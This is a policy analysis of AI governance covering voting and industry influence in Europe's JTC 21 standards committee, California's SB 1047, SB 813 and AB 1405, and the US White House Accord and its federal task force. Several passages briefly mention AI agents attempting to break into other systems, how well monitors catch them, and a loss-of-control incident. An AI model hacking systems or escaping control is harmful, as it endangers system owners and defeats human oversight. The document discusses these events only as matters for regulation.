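Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Under the CEN-CENELEC (2026) rulebook, each country sends one delegation to the joint committee. The national bodies also appoint experts to the working groups that write the drafts. These experts serve in a personal capacity and don't vote on the finished standard.

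A finished draft goes through a 12-week enquiry, in which the public can comment and the national bodies vote. The national bodies normally vote again on the final text, which they can only accept or reject, as under the closed rule in section 2.

On the AI Board, Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. CEN also considers population. A standard needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the countries voting, and the supporting countries must have at least 65 per cent of the voting countries' total population. If the Commission requested the standard, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the EU, Norway and Iceland. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the count of the 29 decides if the two results differ.

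Suppose Germany, France and Austria vote against a draft and everyone else votes for it. With the 2026 weights, the result is as follows.

| Count | Countries in favour | Share of population in favour |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 members | 31 (91%) | 74.3% |
| The 29 members | 26 (90%) | 64.7% |

The draft passes the first count and narrowly fails the second. The technical board then discusses it, and if the board can't agree, the 29 decide by another weighted vote. So three countries can stop a standard that 31 others want. Austria's vote is decisive. CEN ignores abstentions, so if Austria abstained, the share in favour would be 66 per cent and the draft would pass.

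CENELEC uses different weights and requires 71 per cent of the weighted vote, plus a simple majority of countries. Germany and France have 29 votes each and Austria has 10, out of 333 for the 29 countries. If the same three opposed a draft and every other country supported it, the draft would pass with 79.6 per cent. If Italy also opposed it, support would fall to 70.9 per cent and the draft would fail. Each draft follows the rules of whichever organisation leads the work on it.

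### Influence without a vote

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. They can attend meetings as observers, comment on drafts and appoint experts to working groups. If the committee overrules their sustained opposition, it has to record the fact.

They therefore have a voice and some power to make proposals. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group that tries to widen participation, while the environmental organisation mostly monitors the work. Small firms may not want the same rules as consumers, though, because they have to pay for what the committee decides, like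 the Victorian ratepayers in section 3.

Large companies can also influence the votes. Each national body has a "mirror committee" that decides the country's position, and a company can join the mirror committee in every country where it has an office. A company active in Germany, France and Austria could try to persuade all three committees to reject a draft, but it would still need the other members' agreement because mirror committees work by consensus.

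People involved in writing the standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts from different countries had defended the same position and turned out to work for the same company. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the agreed national position, but can argue for it with more or less conviction.

Few civil society groups can match this presence. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they made up 4 per cent of the French mirror committee, while industry made up more than half. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. In Britain, which is not among the 29 countries that make the final decision on these standards, only two of the committee's 89 members came from civil society.

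### Counting the experts

JTC 21 does not publish the names of its experts. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites in late 2024 and found 143 people described, by themselves or by others, as taking part. It classed 54 as representing corporations and 24 as consultants, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones.

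The list was incomplete, since the Commission said there were more than 200 experts. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online, but consultants may be overrepresented because they have a commercial reason to advertise theirs.

JTC 21's own questionnaire, sent out in March 2025, gave a different result. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half the members. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was in the majority. The categories may explain part of the difference, because a self-employed consultant could count as "independent" in one survey and as a business interest in the other. Outsiders can't check this, because the results are on a restricted platform that identifies each expert only by the national body that appointed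 them.

Neither survey measures who does the work. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them.

### What it costs to take part

Anyone with relevant expertise can ask to join a national body, but many of these bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel. The time required is the biggest burden. One participant from a nonprofit waited nine months for access to the documents. Some issues also come up in the international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, where the four European organisations have no automatic right to attend. Following an issue there as well takes roughly twice the staff.

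These costs add to the imbalance that Olson described (section 4). A multinational can recover an expert's salary many times over if the expert helps remove an expensive test from a standard, while a charity that keeps the test in earns nothing from doing so.

The EU gives the four organisations grants, which the Commission says cover most of their costs. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not only those on AI. If a full-time specialist costs €100,000 a year, this amount pays for fewer than four. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, argue that academics should take part far more than they do, but acknowledge that the opportunity costs that keep civil society out are difficult to overcome. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, an EU advisory committee, recommends more funding and simpler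 access.

### The dispute over risk

In May 2023, before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management and quality management. Large American companies wanted to reuse the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

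Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants. Fixing the tool would cost €2 million, and the firm expects to lose €500,000 in fines and sales if it does nothing. A firm that considers only its own risk might leave the tool as it is. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants matters regardless of how much the firm loses from it.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The experts eventually agreed to go through the international standard line by line and keep only what suited the Act. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management duties.

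Commission officials attend JTC 21 without a vote, but the Commission can deny a standard legal effect by refusing to list it. Even if national bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unanimously, that would not have given firms a presumption of conformity. The European Commission (2025) said it was much more involved in this work than usual. In February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

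The working group unanimously agreed on a quality management draft in October 2025 and sent it out for public comment. The risk management draft took longer. By November, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the experts had dealt with requests to reconsider the definitions and general requirements but were still working through objections to the clause on the risk management process. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported after that month's meeting in Copenhagen that the public enquiry on that draft should follow soon.

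A better definition of risk does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to describe a process, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. The recruitment firm could complete every step for finding and reducing bias and still sell a tool that discriminates. A fixed limit on bias would be easier to enforce, but the experts would have to choose one limit for very different products, and a technical committee probably should not make that choice.

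### Late standards and later duties

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but that April ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) told readers to expect delays. In October, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would complete the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Drafts that passed the enquiry vote could also be published without a second vote.

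The first measure gave more proposal power to people who could already afford to take part. The second saves eight weeks of voting, which is little compared with the delay. Normally, a committee can skip the second vote only if it has made no technical changes after the enquiry. ETUC mentions no such condition in its summary of the new measures. Without one, experts could change a draft after the countries' final vote.

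Several committee members warned that the faster process could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. JTC 21's chair drew up a plan to address the experts' concerns.

The missing standards also led to calls to postpone the Act. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. The 2026 Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, giving suppliers 16 and 12 more months. During the delay, job applicants have to rely on older laws, such as those against discrimination.

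### Who or what caused the delay

Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at ISO. The companies had a motive, since a firm that expects to spend €3 million a year on compliance saves €4 million if the duties start 16 months late. But the investigation produced no direct evidence of this. Companies also couldn't know in 2023 that legislators would postpone the duties. If the dates had stayed the same, late standards would have left firms with new duties and no agreed way to meet them.

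The need for broad agreement probably slowed the work too. The risk management draft was already late before any country could vote on it, so the weighted vote did not block it directly. But under the rulebook, experts are supposed to keep national positions in mind so that members don't reject the draft later, which gives a determined minority influence from the start. Requiring more votes could help the public good in section 2, where every member lost from delay, but a firm that gains from delay can use the same requirement to postpone a duty.

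The difficulty of the subject best explains which drafts fell furthest behind. The same working group, under the same rules, finished its quality management draft before its risk management draft. The standards on bias and dataset quality were at an even earlier stage, with first working drafts tentatively due in December 2025. On these subjects, experts have to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which harmonised standards had not done before. Companies may also have the most to lose on these subjects, so it is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from that of company resistance.

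Whatever caused the delay, suppliers benefited from it because of the Omnibus, and this may encourage them to work slowly next time. The Commission could reduce that incentive by writing the rules itself when standards are late, as the Act allows. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### The case for consensus

CEN-CENELEC's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The standards bodies defend consensus by arguing that a rule works better if the people who must apply it have agreed to it. For example, companies can object to a bias test that needs data most employers don't collect. The Commission also argues that rule-makers need industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of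 the standards.

This is a good reason to have companies in the working groups, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission refused, because members of those groups must declare no conflict of interest, which would exclude every AI supplier. JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer, and each consultant's clients, without excluding anyone.

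The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 after Corporate Europe Observatory complained. In her letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the standards work. But she was not satisfied with public access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

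## California from a proposed public board to private verifiers

Private committees draft Europe's AI standards, and national bodies vote on them. California has considered several other ways to divide that work. In 2024, its legislature passed a bill to create a nine-member public board with power over the rules for the most advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under two laws he signed in September 2026, a state agency will approve or register private organisations that check AI systems, and companies can decide whether to hire one.

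### The Board of Frontier Models

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) already included a state body to oversee these models. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), legislators planned to put this body, the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the division and expanded the board to nine members.

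| Seats | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source community | 1, chosen by the governor | 1, chosen by the governor |
| AI industry | 1, chosen by the governor | 1, chosen by the governor |
| Experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure | None | 3, chosen by the governor |
| Academics | 1, chosen by the governor | 2, chosen by the Speaker of the Assembly |
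| No set background | 1 chosen by the Speaker, 1 by the Senate Rules Committee | 2, chosen by the Senate Rules Committee |

The share of seats for industry and the open-source community fell from two in five to two in nine. But the governor would have appointed a majority of both boards, subject to Senate confirmation, and under the final text could have dismissed those members at any time.

The board's powers also changed. In June, it was to supervise a division that would accredit auditors and review developers' yearly certifications. Under the final bill, the Government Operations Agency would have written the rules on audits and on how much computing brought a model under the law, and the board could only have approved or rejected them. The agency's guidance on preventing catastrophic harm would also have needed the board's approval. The board could not have blocked a model's release,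 and the attorney general would have enforced the law in court.

Suppose the agency had proposed raising the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^27, which would have exempted a developer whose model used 5 × 10^26. Five members could have rejected the change, but they could not have set a different threshold themselves. The governor also appoints the head of the agency, and so would have chosen both the official proposing the change and most of the members voting on it. The legislature's four appointees would have needed the vote of at least one of the governor's appointees to reject the change.

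The final bill barred members from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. This rule was much stricter than those for the fishery councils in section 4. An OpenAI employee could not have taken the industry seat. It would probably have gone to someone from a company too small for the law to cover, or to someone who had left the industry.

The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom acknowledged the risks but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. The board's membership does not seem to have been his main concern.

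### SB 53 and the decisions it leaves to companies

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating advanced models. He signed the next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each company decides what its plan contains, and the attorney general decides whether to seek penalties if the company breaks the law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version also required a yearly outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement.

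No board votes on SB 53's rules. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said that the state's Department of Technology would recommend updates each year, based partly on stakeholder input, but changing the law takes a new bill. A company that wants a higher threshold has to persuade both houses and the governor in public, whereas under SB 1047 five board members could have approved a new threshold. This makes it harder for companies to win favours privately, but also harder to tighten the law quickly.

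Californians elect their attorney general, but few will base their vote on AI enforcement alone because, unlike the elected electricity commissioners in section 4, an attorney general has many other duties.

### Dean Ball's case for private governance

In 2025, Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed an alternative to a public board. The government would authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models.

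Ball argued that models change almost weekly and that a definition based on computing power can miss new kinds of model, as happened with models trained to reason step by step. He therefore favored oversight of a company's practices as a whole, and he doubted that a government agency could adapt fast enough. He also thought a private body could help developers share safety research that competition law might stop them from sharing directly.

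The other part comes from public choice, the branch of economics that assumes officials and interest groups pursue their own interests in politics. The professions that AI threatens (section 4) have most to gain from influencing a single central regulator. If a lawyers' association persuaded a national AI agency to ban legal advice from chatbots, the ban would apply everywhere, whereas developers could switch to another body if the association persuaded only one of five private ones.

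But developers could also leave a body because it was too strict. Ball recognised the danger of a "race to the bottom" and included safeguards against it, but he regarded competition between private bodies as essential. Competition can produce cheaper and better tests if developers want good advice, but it rewards the least demanding body if they mainly want a certificate.

### From a legal defence to a piece of evidence

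Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored a California bill with a similar design, though he wrote that his views were his own. The bill, SB 813, originally dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the committee's analysis show how it changed after it became an AI bill.

| Version | Who would choose the verifiers | What verification would be worth in court |
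|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney general | A defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| Revised version, 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
| July 2026 | An agency, using a seven-member commission's criteria | Evidence that a court can consider |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Evidence that a court can consider |

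The first AI version went further than Ball, because it protected certified developers from claims for injury or property damage in general, not only claims arising from customers' misuse. An injured person would have lost even after proving that the model caused the harm. The revised version let that person try to show that the developer had been careless. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

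The commission in the July version would have had very different members from SB 1047's board. Two seats were for businesses that developed or used AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The others were for an accountant with experience checking technology systems, an academic who had studied AI safety, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, and the attorney general or a deputy. The July version also lacked SB 1047's ban on members with a financial interest in the companies they regulated.

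The accountant might also have gained from the commission's decisions, since the commission would have written the criteria for a new kind of audit. Together, the two businesses and the accountant would have been one vote short of a majority.

Encode, an AI safety group, wanted the legislature to choose some of the board's members so that no branch of government had too much influence. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to give one appointment each to the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. But the same amendments replaced a seat for the president of the state's accountancy board, or a deputy, with one for an accountant chosen by the governor. The governor's appointees fell from five to four, still a majority of the seven seats.

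By August, legislators had dropped the commission. The Government Operations Agency alone will decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organisation", and it has until January 2028 to publish its criteria. It must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer groups and unions have a weaker position, because the agency must consult them only "as appropriate".

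Engineers from competing companies can correct one another's claims about what is technically possible. But like the dentists in section 4, they may all prefer a cheap test. The agency has to send the groups' findings to the legislature, which at least gives others a chance to object.

### Who pays the verifiers

SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The verifier must also be free from the company's control. The law does not say who may sit on a verifier's own board, so the agency will have to decide whether, for example, a former OpenAI executive may serve on one.

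Even if verifiers cannot be paid by result, they may still hope to be hired again. Suppose two verifiers each charge $2 million. The strict one will not approve a model until the developer has spent $30 million on better safeguards, while the lenient one will approve it now. Under the first version of SB 813 to address AI, either certificate would have protected the developer from the same lawsuits, so the developer would have saved $30 million by choosing the lenient verifier. The enacted law reduces the advantage of that choice, because a court can ask how thorough the audit was.

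It also gives companies less reason to hire a verifier at all. SB 813 does not require them to, and a company that expects little benefit in court may not bother. Some will probably still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, or to satisfy laws such as the one in Illinois.

There is good evidence that this kind of conflict matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Economists including Esther Duflo found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does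 not show how much changing the payment alone would have achieved.

Anthropic suggested a similar arrangement for AI in a policy framework that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July. Government or pooled funding would keep evaluators from depending on any single developer for money. SB 813 does not provide such funding, but it requires verifiers to report changes in their funding annually to the agency and the legislature. They may withhold details to protect trade secrets or security.

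### The register of auditors

The second law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct these audits. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules.

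A registered auditor may not check its own work, or audit a company if the auditor has an interest that would reasonably be expected to affect its judgement. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for whatever is under review.

Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier versions barred an auditor from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. Someone could therefore sign a favourable report and apply to the company a few days later.

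A later amendment also exempted licensed accountants from the law's independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must refer the case to the California Board of Accountancy, a licensing board where members of the public hold eight of the 15 seats. The exemption favours an identifiable group, but it has a plausible public rationale, since accountants already have detailed conflict-of-interest rules and duplicating them would cost money.

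The register could favour large firms. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that a 2025 version would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. Registration fees may cover the agency's costs, and if 50 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000. An international accounting firm could easily pay this, but a small nonprofit with no ties to developers might decide not to register.

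### Supporters and opponents

SB 813's registered supporters in July included Fathom, Omidyar Network, Children Now, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI. TechNet opposed the bill, arguing that companies would face conflicting standards in different states. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it, arguing that no seven people could know enough to judge AI in healthcare, finance, transport and every other field.

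The Chamber's objection was reasonable, although the commission could have relied on working groups, as the committee suggested. The objection may help explain why the commission was dropped, but dropping it also avoided the cost of a new body. The groups that took positions were responding to the version with a commission, so we can't infer what they thought of the law that passed. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly approved the final version by 67 votes to six and the Senate by 37 to none.

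AB 1405 attracted less resistance at first. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's early analysis, *AB 1405*, listed no opponents, only a letter from the Business Software Alliance warning that audits were costly and the industry was still developing. The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups later opposed the bill, partly because AI auditing had no settled standards or professional oversight. Writing such standards became part of the argument for both laws.

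Neither law requires a developer to change a model or delay its release, which probably made them easier to accept than SB 1047. A broad majority for a voluntary scheme is weak evidence that legislators would support a compulsory one.

### The governor's advisers

In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that told the Government Operations Agency to carry out both laws faster. It also told the agency to gather experts and prepare recommendations with the governor's emergency services office. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the proposals under consideration:

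- Independent evaluators would work inside the leading AI companies and check their safety claims.
- Developers would have to build an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models.
- The state's definition of a critical safety incident would cover a loss of control like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

On 23 September, Newsom named four advisers. Jason Goldman was the first chief digital officer at the White House, and Alondra Nelson used to run its science office. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, advised the US AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic about its trust while the trust was being designed, has long argued that governments should license competing private regulators. Her version, however, would require companies to buy the services of one of these regulators, so even a strict one would have some customers.

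The four can influence the recommendations but have no vote, and an obligation to admit evaluators or build a shutoff would almost certainly need a new law. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, a year before the deadline for the verifiers' criteria and two years before the auditors' register has to open. Unless the agency finishes early or the federal government overrides the state's laws, the next governor's appointees will decide who qualifies as independent.

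## The White House Accord and the federal task force

For nine months, the US government had an AI board on which company heads served with some of their critics. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to advise it on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, civil rights leaders and academics. The board could only advise, and its main product was a framework of voluntary responsibilities for developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. In January 2025, the incoming Trump administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees.

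In the autumn of 2026, the administration split the work between six companies, which signed a pledge to regulate themselves, and a task force made up mainly of officials, which began studying what the government should do.

### Who wrote the Accord

The pledge began with a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, as Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the main AI companies could accept before their next meeting with President Trump. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped get companies to join.

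On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

Zuckerberg therefore had much of the proposal power, a year after Meta refused to sign the European code of practice. But any company could decline to sign, so his draft had to suit each one whose signature mattered. Requiring everyone's agreement favours mild commitments here, because the companies would pay for stricter controls while most of the benefit would go to other people. In section 2, the same requirement favoured the public good because every voter shared in its benefits.

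### What the companies promised

The Accord fits on one page. The table lists its commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), with their likely benefits and drawbacks.

| Commitment | Who would benefit | Likely cost to signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models for dangerous capabilities, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Everyone | Potentially high, but each company decides how strict to be |
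| Empower an internal team to check the controls and fix problems | Everyone, if the controls are good | Low |
| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Everyone, if the findings lead to changes | Moderate |
| Have an independent board committee oversee the work | Everyone, if the committee can resist management | Low, especially for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety committees |
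| Meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices | Everyone if the companies publish the standards, otherwise only those at the meetings | Low |

Preventing models from breaking into other people's systems is clearly a public good. The other commitments are ways to do this, and their value depends on details the companies have not yet settled.

The outside audit assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Suppose one company designs a monitor to catch 60 per cent of its agents' attempted break-ins, and it does. Another company aims for 99 per cent and catches 95. The first company could get the better report because its monitor met its target, even though it missed 40 per cent of attempts and the other company's missed 5 per cent.

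The Accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, this will create the same conflict of interest as at the factories in Gujarat. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's board, and the commitment to hire them does not mention publishing their findings. If a company keeps them private, it will have no duty under the Accord to warn its competitors about a serious flaw it learns of.

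### What happens if a company breaks its promise

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the Accord's text, turning the commitments into law may make sense later.

A broken promise could still have legal consequences. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as consumer deception. It could try the same argument against a company that signed the Accord but never hired an auditor. It would have more trouble with a company that hired a lenient auditor, because the commitments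 are so general.

### The task force

Trump announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Clayton chairs it and has three vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

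At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force formally established itself for 120 days and divided up the work.

| Task | Led by |
|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC |
| Putting the Accord into practice | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
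| Risk study | David Sacks |

The White House released little detail about the task force, so most of what outsiders know about its charter comes from the press. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's report must cover risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes studying whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. But officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk.

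The first meeting produced plans but no rules. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force will develop a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The White House said the members had not discussed any new laws.

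The task force will also ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on the risks. The council consists largely of technology executives and investors. The 13 members Trump named in March 2026 included Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The man who drafted the Accord and the man who recruited companies to sign it may therefore help write the government's assessment of whether AI needs stricter control. They know the industry well, but they would also bear some of the cost if the council recommended binding rules.

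### Decisions up to December 2026

On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force of department lawyers and the FBI. It will coordinate criminal and civil AI cases and comment on proposed laws, aiming to support innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Stephen Weiss, one of its leaders, said in ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* that the department would also press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave.

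After further talks with the government, the companies agreed to deadlines for the Accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from early December, says they committed to setting up their internal teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of the year. The independent committee that will review compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

If the 120 days began on 15 October, the task force's own report is due around 12 February, less than two weeks later. By then the task force should know whether the companies have hired auditors, but probably not much about what the auditors have found. Officials can extend its work or hand that work to a government agency.

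OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a more permanent body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports, according to Austin (2026) in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation of this kind.

Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Austin objects that the Authority works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, and that the AI body would have no such supervisor. Most brokers who deal with the public also have to belong to the Authority. If membership of the AI body were voluntary, a developer could leave when a test became too expensive.

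### Overriding state laws

The administration has been trying to stop states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a group to challenge state AI laws in court. The department announced the group in January 2026, and the new task force has taken over its staff and open matters.

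Trump also wants Congress to legislate on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes his March 2026 legislative framework as covering subjects including child protection, free speech and innovation. The framework also recommended overriding state AI laws that place undue burdens on developers. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state laws such as California's new scheme for AI auditors remain in force unless Congress or a court intervenes.

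A single national rule would spare companies from meeting different requirements in each state and stop a strict state from imposing costs on people elsewhere. But if Congress overrode the state laws and left the Accord in their place, it would replace duties that state officials can enforce with promises that may be unenforceable. Developers would save money, while people in states such as Illinois would lose protections that their legislators had voted for.

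### Being heard without a seat

Consumer groups and civil liberties advocates have no seat on the task force, which has said only that it will "engage with" them. Tran and colleagues' study of public comments, published in November 2026, gives some idea of what groups without a seat can contribute.

The researchers started with 13,698 comments to ten federal agencies and kept about a fifth after removing mass mailings and attachments shorter than two pages. Individuals had written about 80 per cent of the short attachments they removed, so the results mainly describe what organisations tell regulators. On comments the researchers had labelled by hand, their language model found more than 80 per cent of the citations, and at least 80 per cent of those it identified were correct.

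Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies, and more than three times as many legal sources, after adjustment for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly. Companies that cite little may therefore be leaving the legal argument to their associations. A regulator that looked only at companies' own comments would underestimate the evidence industry submits.

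Much of the research was also new, and about 42 per cent of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. When companies cited research by their own staff, the share was 64 per cent, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The company figure is based on only 117 citations, but it suggests that regulators need people who can evaluate unreviewed work.

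Consultation can thus bring in much evidence, particularly from universities and civil society, but it doesn't require anyone to act on it. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a public comment. Those agencies had a legal duty to consider comments on a proposed rule. The task force has not proposed a rule, so a consumer group that sends it evidence may not get a reply.

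### Does the small coalition explain the result?

Selectorate theory predicts that leaders who need few supporters will reward them with private benefits. Clayton needs only Trump's support, because Trump chose the task force's leaders and receives its report.

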